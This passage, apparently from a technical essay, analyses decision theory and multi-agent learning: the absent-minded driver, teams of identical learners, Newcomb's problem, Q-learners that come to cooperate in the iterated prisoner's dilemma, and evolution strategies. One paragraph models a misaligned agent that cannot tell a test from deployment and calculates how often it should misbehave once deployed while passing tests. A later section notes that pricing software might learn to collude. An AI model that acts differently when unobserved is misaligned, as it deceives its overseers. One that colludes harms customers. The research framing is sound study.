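*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) calls this way of forming beliefs generalised thirding. The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a subject once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and the subject never remembers an earlier waking. On waking, thirders put the chance of heads at 1/3, because a third of all wakings follow heads, while halvers keep it at 1/2. Generalised double halving extends the halvers' answer by keeping the probability of each whole trip unchanged, however many junctions the trip contains.

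An evidential driver chooses correctly with halving beliefs, which split the probability of each longer trip equally between its two junctions. Such a driver treats a change of mind as a change at both junctions, so the value of switching to $q$ is $4q - 3q^2$, and again $q = 2/3$ is best. The other two combinations give the wrong answer. A causal driver with halving beliefs settles at about 0.74, because these beliefs make the second junction seem too unlikely. An evidential driver with thirding beliefs prefers about 0.53, because that driver counts the longer trips twice, once through the beliefs and once through the assumption that the choice changes at both junctions.

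The driver is one case of a general result. In a single-player game with imperfect recall, the player may forget earlier observations or actions, and a strategy assigns action probabilities to each set of situations that the player cannot tell apart. Call such a set $I$. Tewolde and colleagues prove that for any strategy $\mu$ that ever reaches $I$,

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial \mu(a \mid I)} = \mathrm{Fr}(I \mid \mu) \times \mathrm{EU}(a \mid \mu, I),$$

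where $\mathrm{Fr}(I \mid \mu)$ is the expected number of visits to $I$, and $\mathrm{EU}(a \mid \mu, I)$ is the value that a causal reasoner with thirding beliefs gives to taking action $a$ just this once. The left-hand side describes a small change at *every* visit, which is how an evidential theorist would think of it. To first order, though, its effect is the total effect of changing one visit at a time.

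A strategy therefore satisfies such a causal reasoner at every decision point it reaches if and only if it is a KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) point of ex ante utility. At a KKT point, no small shift of probability that keeps the probabilities valid increases that utility to first order. Philosophers would call the strategy ratifiable, since each action the agent takes is best given that the agent is following the strategy.

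The result covers only first-order effects. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, a forgetful player earns 5 by going left at one visit and right at the next. A player who always picks the centre gains nothing by changing one choice, so a causal reasoner would keep that strategy. But moving a probability of $\epsilon/2$ to each side at both visits would gain $5\epsilon^2/4$, and an evidential reasoner with halving beliefs would see that gain. In general, every ex ante optimal strategy is acceptable to the evidential reasoner, and every strategy acceptable to the evidential reasoner is also acceptable to the causal one, but neither converse holds.

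### Teams that share a reward

A team whose members cannot communicate is in much the same position as the driver. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang, Oesterheld et al., 2024) points out that one forgetful player can represent a whole team, since a member who acts without knowing what the others have seen is like a person who has forgotten it. The 2023 paper gives the example of a content recommender installed on many phones that are out of contact for a day. If every phone followed the same deterministic rule, all users would see the same content and the operator would learn little, so the best shared policy randomises.

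Let $V(p_1, \dots, p_n)$ be the expected reward that all $n$ members receive, where $p_i$ is member $i$'s probability of some action. When one network supplies every $p_i$, the full gradient is the sum of the partial derivatives. If the members are interchangeable, these derivatives are all equal, so

$$\frac{d}{dp}V(p,\dots,p) = n\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial p_1}.$$

The full gradient is $n$ times the individual gradient, so the copy term is $n - 1$ times the individual gradient. An update rule that drops the copy term still moves the policy in the right direction, but with a smaller step. If the rule pools every member's experience, as parameter sharing usually does, it recovers the full gradient exactly.

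The twin prisoner's dilemma differs because evaluating each player's deviation by that player's own reward leaves out the two points that its cooperation gives the other player. Team members all receive the same reward, so a member's own reward already includes what its action earns for the others.

Emmons and colleagues prove a stronger result about where such training can end. Every local optimum in symmetric strategies is a global Nash equilibrium. That is, if no small change that keeps interchangeable players on the same strategy raises the reward, then no player can gain by switching alone to any other strategy.

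To prove this, suppose that one player could gain $g$ by switching to action $a$. Now suppose instead that all $n$ interchangeable players move a small probability $\epsilon$ to $a$. The chance that exactly one player's action changes is roughly proportional to $n\epsilon$, and the chance that two or more change is of order $\epsilon^2$. For small enough $\epsilon$, the single changes dominate. These are beneficial on average, so the team gains about $n\epsilon g$, which means the original strategy was not a local optimum.

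The theorem covers finite games in which every player receives the same payoff. Players that the chosen symmetries of the game can swap must use the same strategy, but not all players need to be interchangeable. If payoffs differ slightly, or the strategy is only close to a local optimum, a weaker version holds in which a player may gain a little by deviating. The proof also requires that players can move a small amount of probability to any single action. Emmons and colleagues warn that many distributions used for continuous actions, such as the bell-shaped Gaussian, do not allow this. The local optimum must also be in the space of strategies, so a network whose weights have stopped moving does not necessarily meet the conditions.

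Where the conditions do hold, engineers who have trained a shared policy to a local optimum cannot improve the team by retraining one member while the others stay fixed.

Changing both players' policies can raise a team's reward even when changing either one alone cannot, as Emmons and colleagues illustrate with two identical self-driving taxis. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. If each taxi drives to work with probability $p$, the expected reward is $1 + 2p(1-p)$, which peaks at 1.5 when $p = 1/2$. Neither taxi can improve on this alone. But if one starts driving to work 60% of the time, the other can raise the team's expected reward to 1.6 by always driving home. If the first then always drives to work, the team earns 2. Emmons and colleagues prove that mixed optima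 are always unstable in this way in games where randomising makes a difference. In their experiments on randomly generated team games, between 36% and 60% of the best symmetric solutions they found were mixed.

### When a team learns the worse convention

A Nash equilibrium can still be a poor one. Consider a game in which two copies each choose $a$ or $b$. Both receive 2 if they both choose $a$, 1 if they both choose $b$, and 0 if they differ. If the player chooses $a$ with probability $p$ and the copy with probability $q$, each expects

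$$V(p,q) = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

The individual gradient is $3q - 1$. With a shared $p$, expected reward is $3p^2 - 2p + 1$ and the full gradient is $6p - 2$, which is twice the individual gradient at $q = p$, as expected for a team of two. Both gradients are negative below $p = 1/3$ and positive above it. A policy that starts at $p = 0.4$ learns $a$ and ends with 2 points, while one that starts at $p = 0.3$ learns $b$ and ends with 1.

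The cause is miscoordination. At $p = 0.3$ the copy usually chooses $b$, so a player who tries $a$ usually gets nothing. Including the copy term does not help, because a small joint shift towards $a$ also produces more mismatches than successes. Only a larger joint shift increases the expected reward, which is 0.67 at $p = 0.3$ and does not exceed that again until $p$ passes about 0.37.

An updateless planner compares whole policies and chooses $a$, because $p = 1$ is worth 2 and every other policy is worth less. The full gradient is also policy-level, but it only measures how the reward would change if every copy changed *slightly*. Following it was enough to find the best policy in the twin prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs, because the shared reward rose steadily all the way to full cooperation, but here it finds the best policy only from some starting points.

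At $p = 1/3$ both gradients vanish and no player can gain alone, so this policy is also a Nash equilibrium. It is the worst shared policy, worth 2/3 of a point. The theorem about symmetric teams shows that local optima are equilibria, but its converse is false because an equilibrium can be a local minimum.

A larger team makes the better convention harder to find. If ten copies receive 2 when all choose $a$, 1 when all choose $b$ and 0 otherwise, the probability of $a$ above which training moves towards $a$ is about 0.48, up from 1/3 with two copies. Training against frozen copies also makes the update depend on past policies. In the two-player game, a learner that now usually chooses $a$ will still move towards $b$ if its stored partner chose $a$ less than a third of the time.

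Emmons and colleagues measured how often this kind of failure happens. They generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, then ran a local optimiser and a model of evolving populations ten times each on every game. The true optimum is hard to compute, so they used the best of the twenty results as the standard. Single runs reached this standard up to 93% of the time in small games with random payoffs, but as little as 24% of the time in larger random games and in coordination games. The best of ten runs matched it at least 87% of the time, so restarting from different random policies helps but does not always work.

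### How hard is the true optimum?

No known method efficiently finds the best shared policy in every game, and there is reason to expect that none exists. Tewolde and colleagues prove in the 2023 paper that it is NP-hard to decide whether a forgetful player has any strategy that reaches a given expected utility. An efficient method for all such games would also efficiently solve a large family of other problems, which computer scientists doubt is possible. Finding a KKT point to moderate precision takes only polynomial time, and following the gradient is practical partly because it aims for a KKT point rather than the best policy.

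Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested how much this costs in practice. They built 61 problems of three kinds: random decision trees, searches in which privacy rules require the agent to forget unsuitable candidates, and simulation problems in which an agent cannot tell a test from real deployment. In one simulation problem, a misaligned agent earns 10 for misbehaving once deployed and 1 for behaving well, but misbehaving in a test ends the game with nothing. The tester runs a test with probability 4/5, up to twice. If the tester makes that choice afresh after a passed test, an agent that behaves well with probability $g$ expects

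$$(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g^2)(10 - 9g).$$

The best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time, which earns 2.43 points. Always misbehaving earns only 2 points but is also a KKT point, so an agent that starts out misbehaving nearly every time would never learn to do better.

The benchmark compares gradient descent with regret matching, a method from game theory that researchers later used to build expert poker programs. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current mixture. It plays actions in proportion to their positive totals and needs no step size. Both methods use the same derivatives of ex ante utility, so both look for strategies that would satisfy the causal reasoner.

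Gradient descent met the researchers' convergence standard on 72% of the problems, even though they reported only the best of four learning rates. RM+, a variant of regret matching, converged on 90%. It also matched the highest value found by any method on 70.5% of the problems, compared with 44.3% for gradient descent. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the optimum when it finishes, finished on only 28%.

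On many of the small problems where Gurobi finished, the other methods also found the optimum, often in less than a second. This is better than the theory guarantees, but it does not always happen. On a random problem with about 42,000 nodes, gradient descent reached a median value of 0.55 and RM+ reached 0.65, while Gurobi found a strategy worth 0.69 before running out of time.

In the worst case, both methods do far worse. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues give a family of problems in which utility is $(x^k - \epsilon)^2/\epsilon$ for a single probability $x$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $k = 20$, the best policy is worth 8.1, but both methods reach a policy worth 0.1 from any start below $x \approx 0.89$. A random start therefore fails about nine times in ten.

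### One policy, several decision theories

A network that has learned to drive past junctions two-thirds of the time may be carrying out the plan that looked best before the trip, as an updateless agent would. It may instead be reasoning about one junction, either causally with thirding beliefs or evidentially with halving beliefs. It may also do no such reasoning and simply have a weight that converged to $\ln 2$. The training reward cannot distinguish these possibilities, because they all produce the same behavior.

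The coordination game also fails to distinguish between the decision theories when training succeeds. A causal theorist who expects its partner to choose $a$ with probability above 1/3 chooses $a$, and after successful training that expectation is correct. Evidential, functional and updateless agents also choose $a$. Good teamwork under a common reward is therefore not evidence for one of these theories over another, whether the team consists of simulated taxis or language-model agents that share a score.

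Failure is a little more informative, because a network that settles on $b$ while knowing the payoffs and knowing that its partner is a copy is not choosing as an updateless planner would. It may be a causal reasoner that correctly expects its partner to play $b$, or it may only have started on the wrong side of 1/3. Its choice also does not show that the update rule ignored the copies, since the full gradient leads to $b$ from the same starting points.

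## Value learners in Newcomb's problem and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

REINFORCE changes the probabilities of actions directly. Value learners instead estimate how much reward each action brings and then favour the actions with the highest estimates. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, the program keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. After it takes action $a$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it updates one entry:

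$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ controls how far the entry moves, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much later rewards count. A game played once has no next state, so each entry is a running average of the rewards that followed its action.

The program also needs a rule for choosing actions from the table. An $\epsilon$-greedy learner usually takes the action with the highest entry, but explores with probability $\epsilon$ by trying another. A softmax learner gives every action some probability and favours high entries more strongly as a setting called the temperature falls.

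The running average in the table estimates an action's value well if the rewards depend only on what the learner does. When copies or predictors of the learner are present, the rewards also depend on how likely the learner was to take that action.

### Newcomb's problem as a learning task

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a player faces a transparent box holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque box holding either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The player can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. A causal decision theorist two-boxes, because the choice cannot change the boxes' contents and taking both adds 1,000 dollars. Evidential, functional and updateless agents one-box, because one-boxers usually find the million.

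A Q-learner's choice depends on what the predictor predicts. Suppose the predictor predicts the act itself and is right 90% of the time. One-boxing then yields $900,000 on average and two-boxing $101,000. The learner's table entries approach these averages, so it one-boxes. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that standard learners, including SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, learned the action with the highest expected utility in versions of both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

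In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study a predictor that knows the player's policy but cannot foresee the random draw. They think this version is more realistic for software. A program can choose pseudo-randomly, but anyone with its source code may be able to work out the probabilities.

The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, cannot represent such a predictor, because its rewards and next states depend only on the current state and action. In the Newcomb-like decision process that Bell and colleagues define, the reward $R(s,a,s',\pi)$ and the next state $T(s,a,\pi)$ also depend on the policy $\pi$. In one of their examples, a self-driving car drives cautiously on randomly chosen days. Other drivers can't tell which days those are, so they treat the car the same every day, and caution looks safe,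 with little downside. Once many cars always drive cautiously and other drivers have learned this, those drivers cut in front of them, so the policy of always driving cautiously does worse than caution did on the randomly chosen days.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and a full opaque box 10. If the player one-boxes with probability $p$, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability $p$. One-boxing therefore earns $10p$ on average and two-boxing earns $5 + 10p$. The policy as a whole earns

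$$p \times 10p + (1-p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.$$

For any fixed policy, one-boxing is worth 5 less than two-boxing. But the expected reward rises linearly with the policy's probability of one-boxing, from 5 if it always two-boxes to 10 if it always one-boxes.

These numbers are the scores from the twin prisoner's dilemma multiplied by 5 and then increased by 5, so −1, 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 5, 10 and 15. The predictor corresponds to a copy that draws its action separately. The −5 corresponds to the individual gradient and the +5 to the full gradient. A Q-learner's table contains an estimate for each act but none for the policy, so the learner compares only acts.

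### Where a value learner can settle

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value learner's policy converges, it converges to a *strongly ratifiable* policy. In every state the learner keeps visiting, such a policy takes only actions with the highest expected reward given that policy.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the learner must become greedy, meaning that the probability of taking an action whose table entry is noticeably below the highest one falls to zero. Second, its table must become accurate, meaning that if the policy converges, the entries converge to the true expected rewards under the limiting policy. Tabular Q-learning satisfies the accuracy condition if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, its learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the problem is continuous, meaning that a small change in the policy changes rewards and transitions only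 slightly.

A greedy learner's policy cannot converge to always one-boxing. If it did, the learner would still explore occasionally and find both boxes full, so its table would converge to 10 for one-boxing and 15 for two-boxing, and it would switch to two-boxing. If the policy converges to always two-boxing, the entries are 0 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, so the learner keeps two-boxing. The only strongly ratifiable policy in this problem is therefore the one with the lowest expected reward. For the absent-minded driver, by contrast, the best plan was ratifiable.

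Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that every continuous Newcomb-like decision process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. A policy $\pi$ is strongly ratifiable if it is optimal in the ordinary decision process where the environment responds as it would to $\pi$, whatever policy the agent follows. A discontinuous problem may have no such policy.

When the learner's environment is an opponent running the same policy in a symmetric game, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the only ratifiable policy is to always defect. In the coordination game with rewards of 2 and 1, the ratifiable policies are always choosing $a$, never choosing it, and choosing it with probability 1/3.

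Without endless exploration, the table may become accurate only for actions that the learner takes infinitely often. A limiting policy then only has to be *weakly* ratifiable, which means that all the actions it takes must be equally good, but an action it never takes may be better. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, including always one-boxing. Suppose a learner starts with entries of 8 for one-boxing and 3 for two-boxing and never explores. It one-boxes every time and receives 10, the most that any policy can earn, because its entry for two-boxing stays at 3 when two-boxing would have brought 15.

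Some optimal policies fail even the weaker test. Bell and colleagues give a problem in which the reward for both actions falls as the policy moves away from an even mixture, but one action always gives 1 more reward than the other. The best policy takes the better action with probability 101/200. A value learner cannot converge to this policy, because the policy sometimes takes the worse action.

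### Learners that keep changing their minds

A learner's policy need not converge. In the puzzle Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death, who has predicted the traveller's policy, is waiting in one of them. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death picks a city at random, with the same probabilities as the traveller, and the traveller earns 10 for avoiding him. The best policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns 5 on average. It is also the only strongly ratifiable policy.

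The two coincide because this is one of the team games from the previous section. Death's draw comes from the traveller's policy, and the reward depends only on whether the two draws differ, so exchanging them doesn't change the reward. The copy term therefore points in the same direction as the individual gradient. In Newcomb's problem, however, exchanging the player's draw with the predictor's can change the reward from 0 to 15.

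An $\epsilon$-greedy learner still cannot settle on the even mixture, because it always gives one action the probability $1-\epsilon$. A softmax learner can mix, and Bell and colleagues tested whether it finds the right mixture in a version where a traveller who meets Death in Aleppo still earns 5. If the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability $a$, the expected reward is $20a - 15a^2$. This is five times that of the absent-minded driver, so $a = 2/3$ is again the best choice and the only ratifiable one. Over tens of thousands of runs, softmax learners reliably found this mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough.

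Lowering the temperature slowly doesn't always make a softmax learner converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action game, the Repellor Problem, in which the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose all three actions equally often. Near that policy, rewards are higher for whichever action the learner already takes most, so a small imbalance grows. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner with a falling temperature almost surely never converges in this game.

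They suspect that the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1, a loss scores −10, and the opponent draws moves from the learner's policy. They have no proof, but their $\epsilon$-greedy learners kept switching between the three moves and spent longer on each one as training went on.

Newcomb's problem can also keep a learner switching, which affects how we read the convergence theorem. Suppose an $\epsilon$-greedy learner explores in 10% of games and uses a small, fixed learning rate. While its table favours one-boxing, $p$ is 0.9, so one-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing averages 14. Exploration tends to raise the entry for two-boxing until it overtakes the entry for one-boxing and the learner switches. Now $p$ is 0.1, the predictor usually leaves the opaque box empty, and two-boxing averages only 6. The learner two-boxes in nine games out of ten, so the entry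 for two-boxing falls quickly. The entry for one-boxing falls towards 1 much more slowly, because the learner rarely updates it. The entry for two-boxing soon drops below it, and the learner goes back to one-boxing.

If we average the updates over this cycle, the two entries balance at about 8.8. One-boxing has the higher entry about 83% of the time, and the learner earns about 8.8 per game. With 1% exploration, one-boxing has the higher entry about 99% of the time. A learner that starts with entries of 0 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing never enters the cycle. With 10% exploration, it earns 5.5 per game.

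The theorem excludes convergence to one-boxing, but the policy in this cycle never converges, so the theorem does not show that Q-learners must two-box. Bell and colleagues also study how often learners whose exploration fades to zero take each action when their policies do not settle. Their conditions exclude a stable split between one-boxing and two-boxing, because the two are not equally good as constant policies, but they do not exclude one-boxing in almost every game. The cycle depends on a predictor that reacts immediately to the learner's current policy. If the predictor reacted slowly, the learner could two-box for longer before the opaque box was usually empty.

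Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient learners for later work. They also suggest a more direct solution, estimating expected reward as a function of the whole policy. Given the function $5 + 5p$, a program can easily find that $p = 1$ is the best choice. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that evaluates policies this way. The agent can keep several hypotheses about the world without assigning probabilities to them, and it picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. It picked the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem, but this does not show that the worst-case rule is needed, since any method that compares the policies' expected rewards would make the same choice.

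### From defection to cooperation with one table

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can respond to what happened in the last round. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) proves that two Q-learners using one table can start out always defecting and learn to cooperate. The paper is motivated by pricing software, since competing shops' programs could learn to keep prices high, which would in effect be cooperation at their customers' expense.

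The state is the pair of moves from the last round, with the player's own move first. Both players look up their next move in the same table, and the program updates that table from the first player's experience. If both cooperate, each earns $2g$, and if both defect, each earns 2. If only one defects, the defector earns $2+g$ and the cooperator earns $g$, where $g$ is between 1 and 2. Most of the experiments use $g = 1.8$, which makes these rewards 3.6, 2, 3.8 and 1.8, and a discount factor of 0.6.

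Four policies matter in this game. The table shows what each does after each pair of moves, where C means cooperate, D means defect, and the player's own move comes first.

| Policy | After DD | After CC | After CD | After DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Lose-shift | C | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | D | C | D | D |
| Pavlov | C | C | D | D |

Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise. After a mismatch, two Pavlov players therefore both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the one after that. Always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov can all be stable, meaning that each chooses the highest-valued action in the table of values it produces. Learners only pass through lose-shift on the way from always defect to Pavlov.

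Without exploration, the learners reach Pavlov if the starting entries are optimistic in the right way. With $g = 1.8$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, mutual defection forever is worth $2/(1-0.6) = 5$ and mutual cooperation forever is worth 9. Alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth 6.5. Bertrand and colleagues' conditions then amount to the following:

- The entry for cooperating after DD starts between 5 and 6.5.
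- The entry for cooperating after CC starts between 6.5 and 9, and above the entry for defecting after DD.

The players start in DD with a table that favours defection in every state. Suppose the entries after DD are 7 for defecting and 6 for cooperating, and the entries after CC are 8.5 for defecting and 8 for cooperating. The learning rate is 0.1.

Both players defect and earn 2, so the entry for defecting after DD falls from 7 towards 5. After 17 rounds it drops below 6, and the policy becomes lose-shift. Both cooperate in round 18 and earn 3.6. But defecting still has the higher entry after CC, so both defect in round 19, and that entry falls from 8.5 to 8.23. They cooperate in round 20 and defect again in round 21, which lowers the entry to 7.99, just below the 8 for cooperating. The policy is now Pavlov, and both players cooperate from round 22 onwards. The entry for cooperating after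 CC rises towards 9, so they never switch back.

If the entry for cooperating after DD had started at 4 instead of 6, the entry for defecting would have levelled off at 5 and the players would have defected forever.

### The outcome that greedy copies never sample

A player who defects while its copy cooperates earns 3.8, more than the 3.6 from mutual cooperation, but this outcome never occurs in the example. The game starts in DD, which looks the same to both players. They read the same row of the same table and take the action with the highest entry, so they make the same move. The next state is therefore CC or DD, which again looks the same to both, so their moves keep matching. The proof for learners without exploration involves only the four table entries for those two states.

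The table therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, which is also the comparison an FDT agent makes in the twin game. The program makes this comparison because it never collects data on mismatched moves. Nothing in it represents the fact that the other player is a copy. REINFORCE behaved the same way when both copies drew their actions with the same random seed.

This is different from ordinary reciprocity, in which a player cooperates because defecting now would lead the other player to defect later. Pavlov does defect after a mismatch, but these learners never experience one, so neither has learned anything from being punished. Their entries for CD and DC favour defection only because they started that way.

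The difference is clearer without the later rounds. In the one-shot twin game, suppose two greedy copies share a table that starts with values of 0.8 for defecting and 0.5 for cooperating. Both defect and earn 0 until the value of defecting falls below 0.5. Then both cooperate, earn 1, and cooperate in every later game. Neither player can reward or punish the other, because each game ends after one move and the learners keep only the two values between games. Cooperation is only weakly ratifiable in this game, so the policy would not converge to it if the copies kept exploring forever with separate random draws.

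Exploration need not have that effect if the copies explore together. If an engineer gives both copies the same random numbers, then whenever one explores, the other tries the same action, so neither defects alone even if exploration never stops. The entries converge to 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whatever their starting values, and the learners cooperate. The copy matches the player's action as well as its policy, like the predictor in the version of Newcomb's problem where ordinary Q-learners one-box.

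### What changes when copies explore separately

Bertrand and colleagues also consider copies that explore independently, so one can defect while the other cooperates. They prove that the players still reach Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability if the exploration rate and the learning rate are both small enough. The proof treats exploration as a rare disturbance. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, at least one player explores in about 2% of rounds, too seldom to move the other entries far while the policy follows much the same path as before.

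Once the players have reached Pavlov, reciprocity becomes important. A player who defects alone after CC gains 0.2 in that round. Both players then defect in the next round, which costs 1.6, or 0.96 after discounting. Lone defection is therefore unprofitable even for a player who has tried it many times. In general, Pavlov is stable under rare exploration if

$$\gamma > \frac{r_{DC} - r_{CC}}{r_{CC} - r_{DD}},$$

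where $r_{DC}$ is the reward for defecting alone and the other terms follow the same pattern. For $g = 1.8$ the threshold is 0.125. It reaches 1 at $g = 4/3$, so below that value no discount factor is high enough.

The players find cooperation because their moves are correlated, and they can keep cooperating when they explore independently because Pavlov punishes defection. In the one-shot game, nothing offsets the gain from a lone defection. Bertrand and colleagues describe earlier analyses of Q-learners without memory, in which constant defection was always stable and full cooperation never was. For some payoffs and exploration rates, those learners could also balance at a point where their two entries were equal and they cooperated part of the time. The switching learner in Newcomb's problem likewise balances where its two entries are equal and takes each action part of the time.

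In experiments with 100 runs at each setting, cooperation was more likely with less exploration and a smaller learning rate. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, where at least one player explores in 36% of rounds, no runs ended in cooperation.

Bertrand and colleagues then replaced the table with a small neural network, whose starting values an engineer cannot set directly. They first trained the network for several hundred iterations against an opponent that moved at random, and then against itself, with exploration falling from 50% to 1%. In the five runs they show, the network went from always defecting to playing Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations.

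Practice against a random opponent seems to help because it leaves the entries for both actions well above the value of mutual defection. With the rewards used for the table, defecting against an opponent that cooperates half the time earns 2.9 per round on average, and cooperating earns 2.7. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the entries become 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every state, while mutual defection is worth 5. When the learner then plays its copy and both defect, the entry for defecting soon falls below the entry for cooperating. Two greedy copies that start with these entries and a learning rate of 0.1 reach Pavlov within ten rounds, even though the entries do not satisfy all of the theorem's conditions.

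The proofs do not cover competitors with separate tables, which Bertrand and colleagues call their main limitation. They cite simulations in which separate learners also cooperated most of the time, switching between strategies but mostly playing Pavlov. Sharing a table makes it easier to prove how Q-learners come to cooperate, but they can also do so with separate tables.

### Policy gradients in the repeated game

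REINFORCE has had less success in this game. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained players that remembered one round, as Bertrand and colleagues' players do. Each game lasted 20 rounds on average and began as if both players had just cooperated. Their possible policies included Pavlov and grim trigger, but training reliably produced cooperation only when a player earned less by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating with one, in which case the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

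Lerer and Peysakhovich's explanation is that learning leads to mutual defection from a larger range of starting policies than to mutual cooperation. Early in training, players choose nearly at random and do not yet punish defection. In their game, mutual cooperation earns 1, mutual defection 0, a lone defector $w$, and a lone cooperator $-1.5w$. If $w$ is 1.5, defecting against a partner who cooperates half the time at random earns 0.75 per round, while cooperating loses 0.625. Players who sample their moves separately experience many such rounds and learn to defect before either has learned to reciprocate. Sharing weights would not prevent this if each player were trained on its own reward, because the average update would still follow the individual gradient.

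No experiment changes only the learning rule while keeping the payoffs, starting values and exploration the same, so we can't yet conclude that Q-learning cooperates and policy gradients defect. The payoffs are very different. If we rescale Bertrand and colleagues' rewards so that mutual defection earns 0 and mutual cooperation earns 1, a lone defector earns 1.125 and a lone cooperator loses 0.125. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's dilemmas, a lone cooperator loses at least 1.5. Bertrand and colleagues also chose favourable starting values and kept exploration low.

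Lerer and Peysakhovich isolated the effect of the reward in two larger games by training some players on their own scores and others on the sum of both players' scores. In the Coin Game, players trained on their own scores learned to take every coin and averaged 2 points against each other, while players trained on the sum took only coins of their own colour and averaged 68. In a version of Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, players trained on their own scores tried to win every rally, while players trained on the sum learned to hit the ball gently back and forth.

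## Evolution strategies and selection among whole networks

Policy gradients and Q-learning both give credit to actions. Evolution strategies give credit to weights: the program changes the whole network at random, lets it play, and keeps more of the changes that scored well. The idea dates from the 1970s. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it could train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Each round has three steps:

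1. Draw $n$ random vectors $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$, each with one number for every weight in the network.
2. For each vector, let a network with weights $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$ play a whole episode, and record its total reward $F_i$. The number $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise.
3. Move the weights towards the noise that scored well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^n F_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

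The program works without identifying which action earned the reward. To reduce the effect of luck, Salimans and colleagues tested noise in pairs, $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, so each pair moves the weights according to the difference between its two scores.

Much of the appeal of evolution strategies is practical. Computers that share the work need to send each other only one score per episode. With 1,440 processor cores, the method trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes. On Atari, it did better than a standard policy-gradient method on 23 games and worse on 28.

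Salimans and colleagues describe policy gradients and evolution strategies as similar ways of smoothing a problem, the first by adding noise to the actions and the second by adding it to the weights. The choice between them mostly affects efficiency when there is only one player, but it can reverse the direction of learning when copies of a network play each other.

### Perturbing the copies together or separately

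In the twin game, the one-weight logistic policy at $w = 0$ cooperates with probability $p = 0.5$. To keep the arithmetic simple, the noise here is either +0.5 or −0.5 ($\sigma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = \pm 1$). The perturbed network then cooperates with probability 0.6225 or 0.3775.

If both copies run on the perturbed weights, each expects $2p - p = p$ points, and the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{2 \times 0.5}\,(0.6225 - 0.3775) = +0.245.$$

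This is close to the full gradient of 0.25, so the network learns to cooperate. If only the player gets the noise and the copy keeps the current weights, the player expects $2 \times 0.5 - p = 1 - p$ points. The two scores then swap, and the estimate is −0.245, close to the individual gradient.

A program could also give each copy its own noise. The result then depends on whose score multiplies that noise, as it did for REINFORCE:

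| Noise in the weights | Score that multiplies the noise | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Same noise in both copies | Player's own | +0.245 |
| Noise in the player only | Player's own | −0.245 |
| Separate noise in each copy | Each player's own | −0.245 |
| Separate noise in each copy | Total for both players | +0.245 |

The copies draw their actions separately in every row. REINFORCE with each player's own reward favoured cooperation only when the copies' *actions* were sufficiently correlated. Here the correlation between their *noise* matters instead. If that correlation is $\rho$, the estimate from a player's own score is $(2\rho - 1) \times 0.245$, which again changes sign at $\rho = 1/2$.

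Evolution strategies behave differently from policy gradients, as some readers of the Kimi note expected, only when all sides share the same noise. Testing whole networks is not enough to produce this difference, because a program can test a whole network against an opponent that does not change with it.

In competitive games such as chess, giving both players the same noise provides no training signal, because a network's expected result against its own copy is zero whatever its weights. The program must therefore test a perturbed network against something else, such as the current network. If an engineer used the same program on the twin game, it would train the network to defect.

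Even with shared noise, a player's score $2b - a$ varies so much from game to game that about 160 pairs of perturbed networks, playing one game each, would be needed for the 0.245 difference to stand out at two standard errors. The average of the two players' rewards has the same expected value and a tenth of the variance, so about 16 pairs would be enough if each game were scored that way.

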